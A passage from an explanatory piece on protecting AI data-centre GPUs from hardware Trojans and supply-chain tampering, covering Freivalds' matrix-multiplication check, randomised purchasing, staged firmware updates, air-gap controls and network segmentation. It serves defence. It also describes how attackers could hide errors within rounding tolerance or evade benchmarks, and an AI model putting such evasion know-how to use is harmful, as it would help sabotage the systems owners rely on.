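Repeating the work on a chip designed by a different company is a better check, because an attacker would have to alter two unrelated designs to produce the same error. The chips may still have something in common, such as their manufacturer, since TSMC makes data-centre GPUs for both Nvidia and AMD. Different chips also round numbers differently, as Möller and colleagues showed, so the owner has to allow for small differences in the results. Repeating all the work would roughly double the cost, so most owners would repeat only a random sample.

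A much cheaper check exists for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in an AI model. A matrix is a table of numbers. Suppose the GPU multiplies matrices A and B and returns C. In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to test whether C = AB without doing the multiplication again. A trusted processor picks a random list of zeros and ones, x, and calculates both

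A(Bx) and Cx

If C is correct, the two results are always equal. If C is wrong, they differ at least half the time.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the GPU returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. If the processor picks x = (1, 1), then Bx is (11, 15) and A(Bx) is (41, 93), while Cx is (41, 94), so the processor detects the error. If it picks x = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), and it misses the error because the zero removes the column that contains it.

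Each new random list gives at least another 50% chance of catching the mistake. After 20 rounds in exact arithmetic, the chance of missing it is at most 1 in 2^20, just under one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the original multiplication takes about 2 trillion operations and 20 rounds of checking take about 12 billion, or 0.6% as many.

Unlike a benchmark, the check doesn't run on the GPU, and the owner can choose which results to check after the GPU has returned them. A Trojan therefore can't evade the check by switching off while it takes place, as it might during a benchmark that it detects.

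Checking every multiplication might still hold up the work, because an ordinary processor is much slower than a GPU. The owner could check a random sample instead. If the GPU corrupts 1% of its multiplications, checking 300 of them finds an error about 95% of the time. A payload that corrupts one multiplication in a billion would almost certainly go undetected. The processor that does the checking should also be in a separate machine, because Lin and colleagues showed that a compromised GPU can take over its host.

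Rounding is a more serious limit. GPUs usually calculate with 16-bit numbers or smaller, so even a correct C won't match exactly, and the owner has to accept small differences. An attacker can hide errors inside that tolerance, including small errors in one direction, which are the most likely to do lasting damage. An owner who recorded the differences over thousands of checks might notice that they were mostly in one direction, but this is an inference rather than a tested defence.

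Freivalds' test also checks only multiplication, so it would not detect stolen data or an error in another step, such as the one that picks a model's next word. If HAMLOCK's Trojan changed the final scores after the multiplications had finished, the test would miss that too.

### Buying and updating with tampering in mind

An owner can make targeted tampering harder by making purchases less predictable. Suppose an organisation orders 1,000 servers for general use and, once they arrive, randomly assigns 100 to its isolated cluster. Someone who had altered ten in transit would, on average, get only one into the cluster. To get ten in, they would have to alter about 100, which would be more work and easier to discover. Buying through several resellers without naming the final user has a similar effect. Neither method helps against a change made to every chip.

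Buying GPUs from more than one maker limits the damage from tampering, because a single trigger could then stop only part of the cluster. It also provides the second kind of chip needed for checking results. However, staff then have to maintain two sets of software and follow two sets of security updates, which creates more opportunities for mistakes.

An owner can stage firmware updates by installing a new version on a few servers, giving them real work for several weeks, and comparing their speed and results with servers that still run the old version. This would catch a faulty update or sabotage that takes effect during the trial, but not a payload timed to activate later. Keeping a copy of the old version also lets the owner go back to it if the GPU allows that.

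Everything that crosses the air gap should go through one controlled point. USB drives carried almost all the known malware that reached isolated networks, so a site could ban personal drives and use new drives that travel in only one direction. Staff can check each file's signature on both sides of the gap and convert models to another number format, which might break a trigger hidden in the exact values. Failed GPUs and drives should not go back to the supplier, since they could contain stolen keys.

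Regular shutdowns would reset many hidden counters, though they would take up some working time. Starting servers on different days would stop simple timers from running out everywhere at once.

### Isolation and segmentation

The most influential advice on protecting AI systems from foreign governments is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including attacks through suppliers, and defines five levels of security. For the highest level, it recommends completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and hardware that lets people use a model but not copy it. In 2025 a separate group, the SL5 Task Force, began writing detailed requirements for that level, including some for supply chains.

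Physically limiting the speed of a network's only outgoing connection can be very effective against theft. At one megabit a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about three months. But RAND's report is about theft, and an owner who followed only its advice on limiting speed would still be exposed to sabotage.

Dividing the cluster into separate segments helps with both problems. Owners should put the BMCs on a separate management network that ordinary users can't reach, so that a compromised server can't switch off or reprogram the others. They should give each group of servers access only to the data it needs, and switch on the host's IOMMU, although GPUBreach got past it. They can also avoid creating encryption keys on GPUs.

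The GPUs themselves are harder to separate. A large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of them, and each GPU's results feed into the others', so one altered GPU can affect the whole model. Separating them into segments works much better when the owner is running finished models, because each small group of GPUs can run a model without the others. The owner can then send the same question to two groups with different hardware and investigate when the outputs differ by more than rounding would explain.
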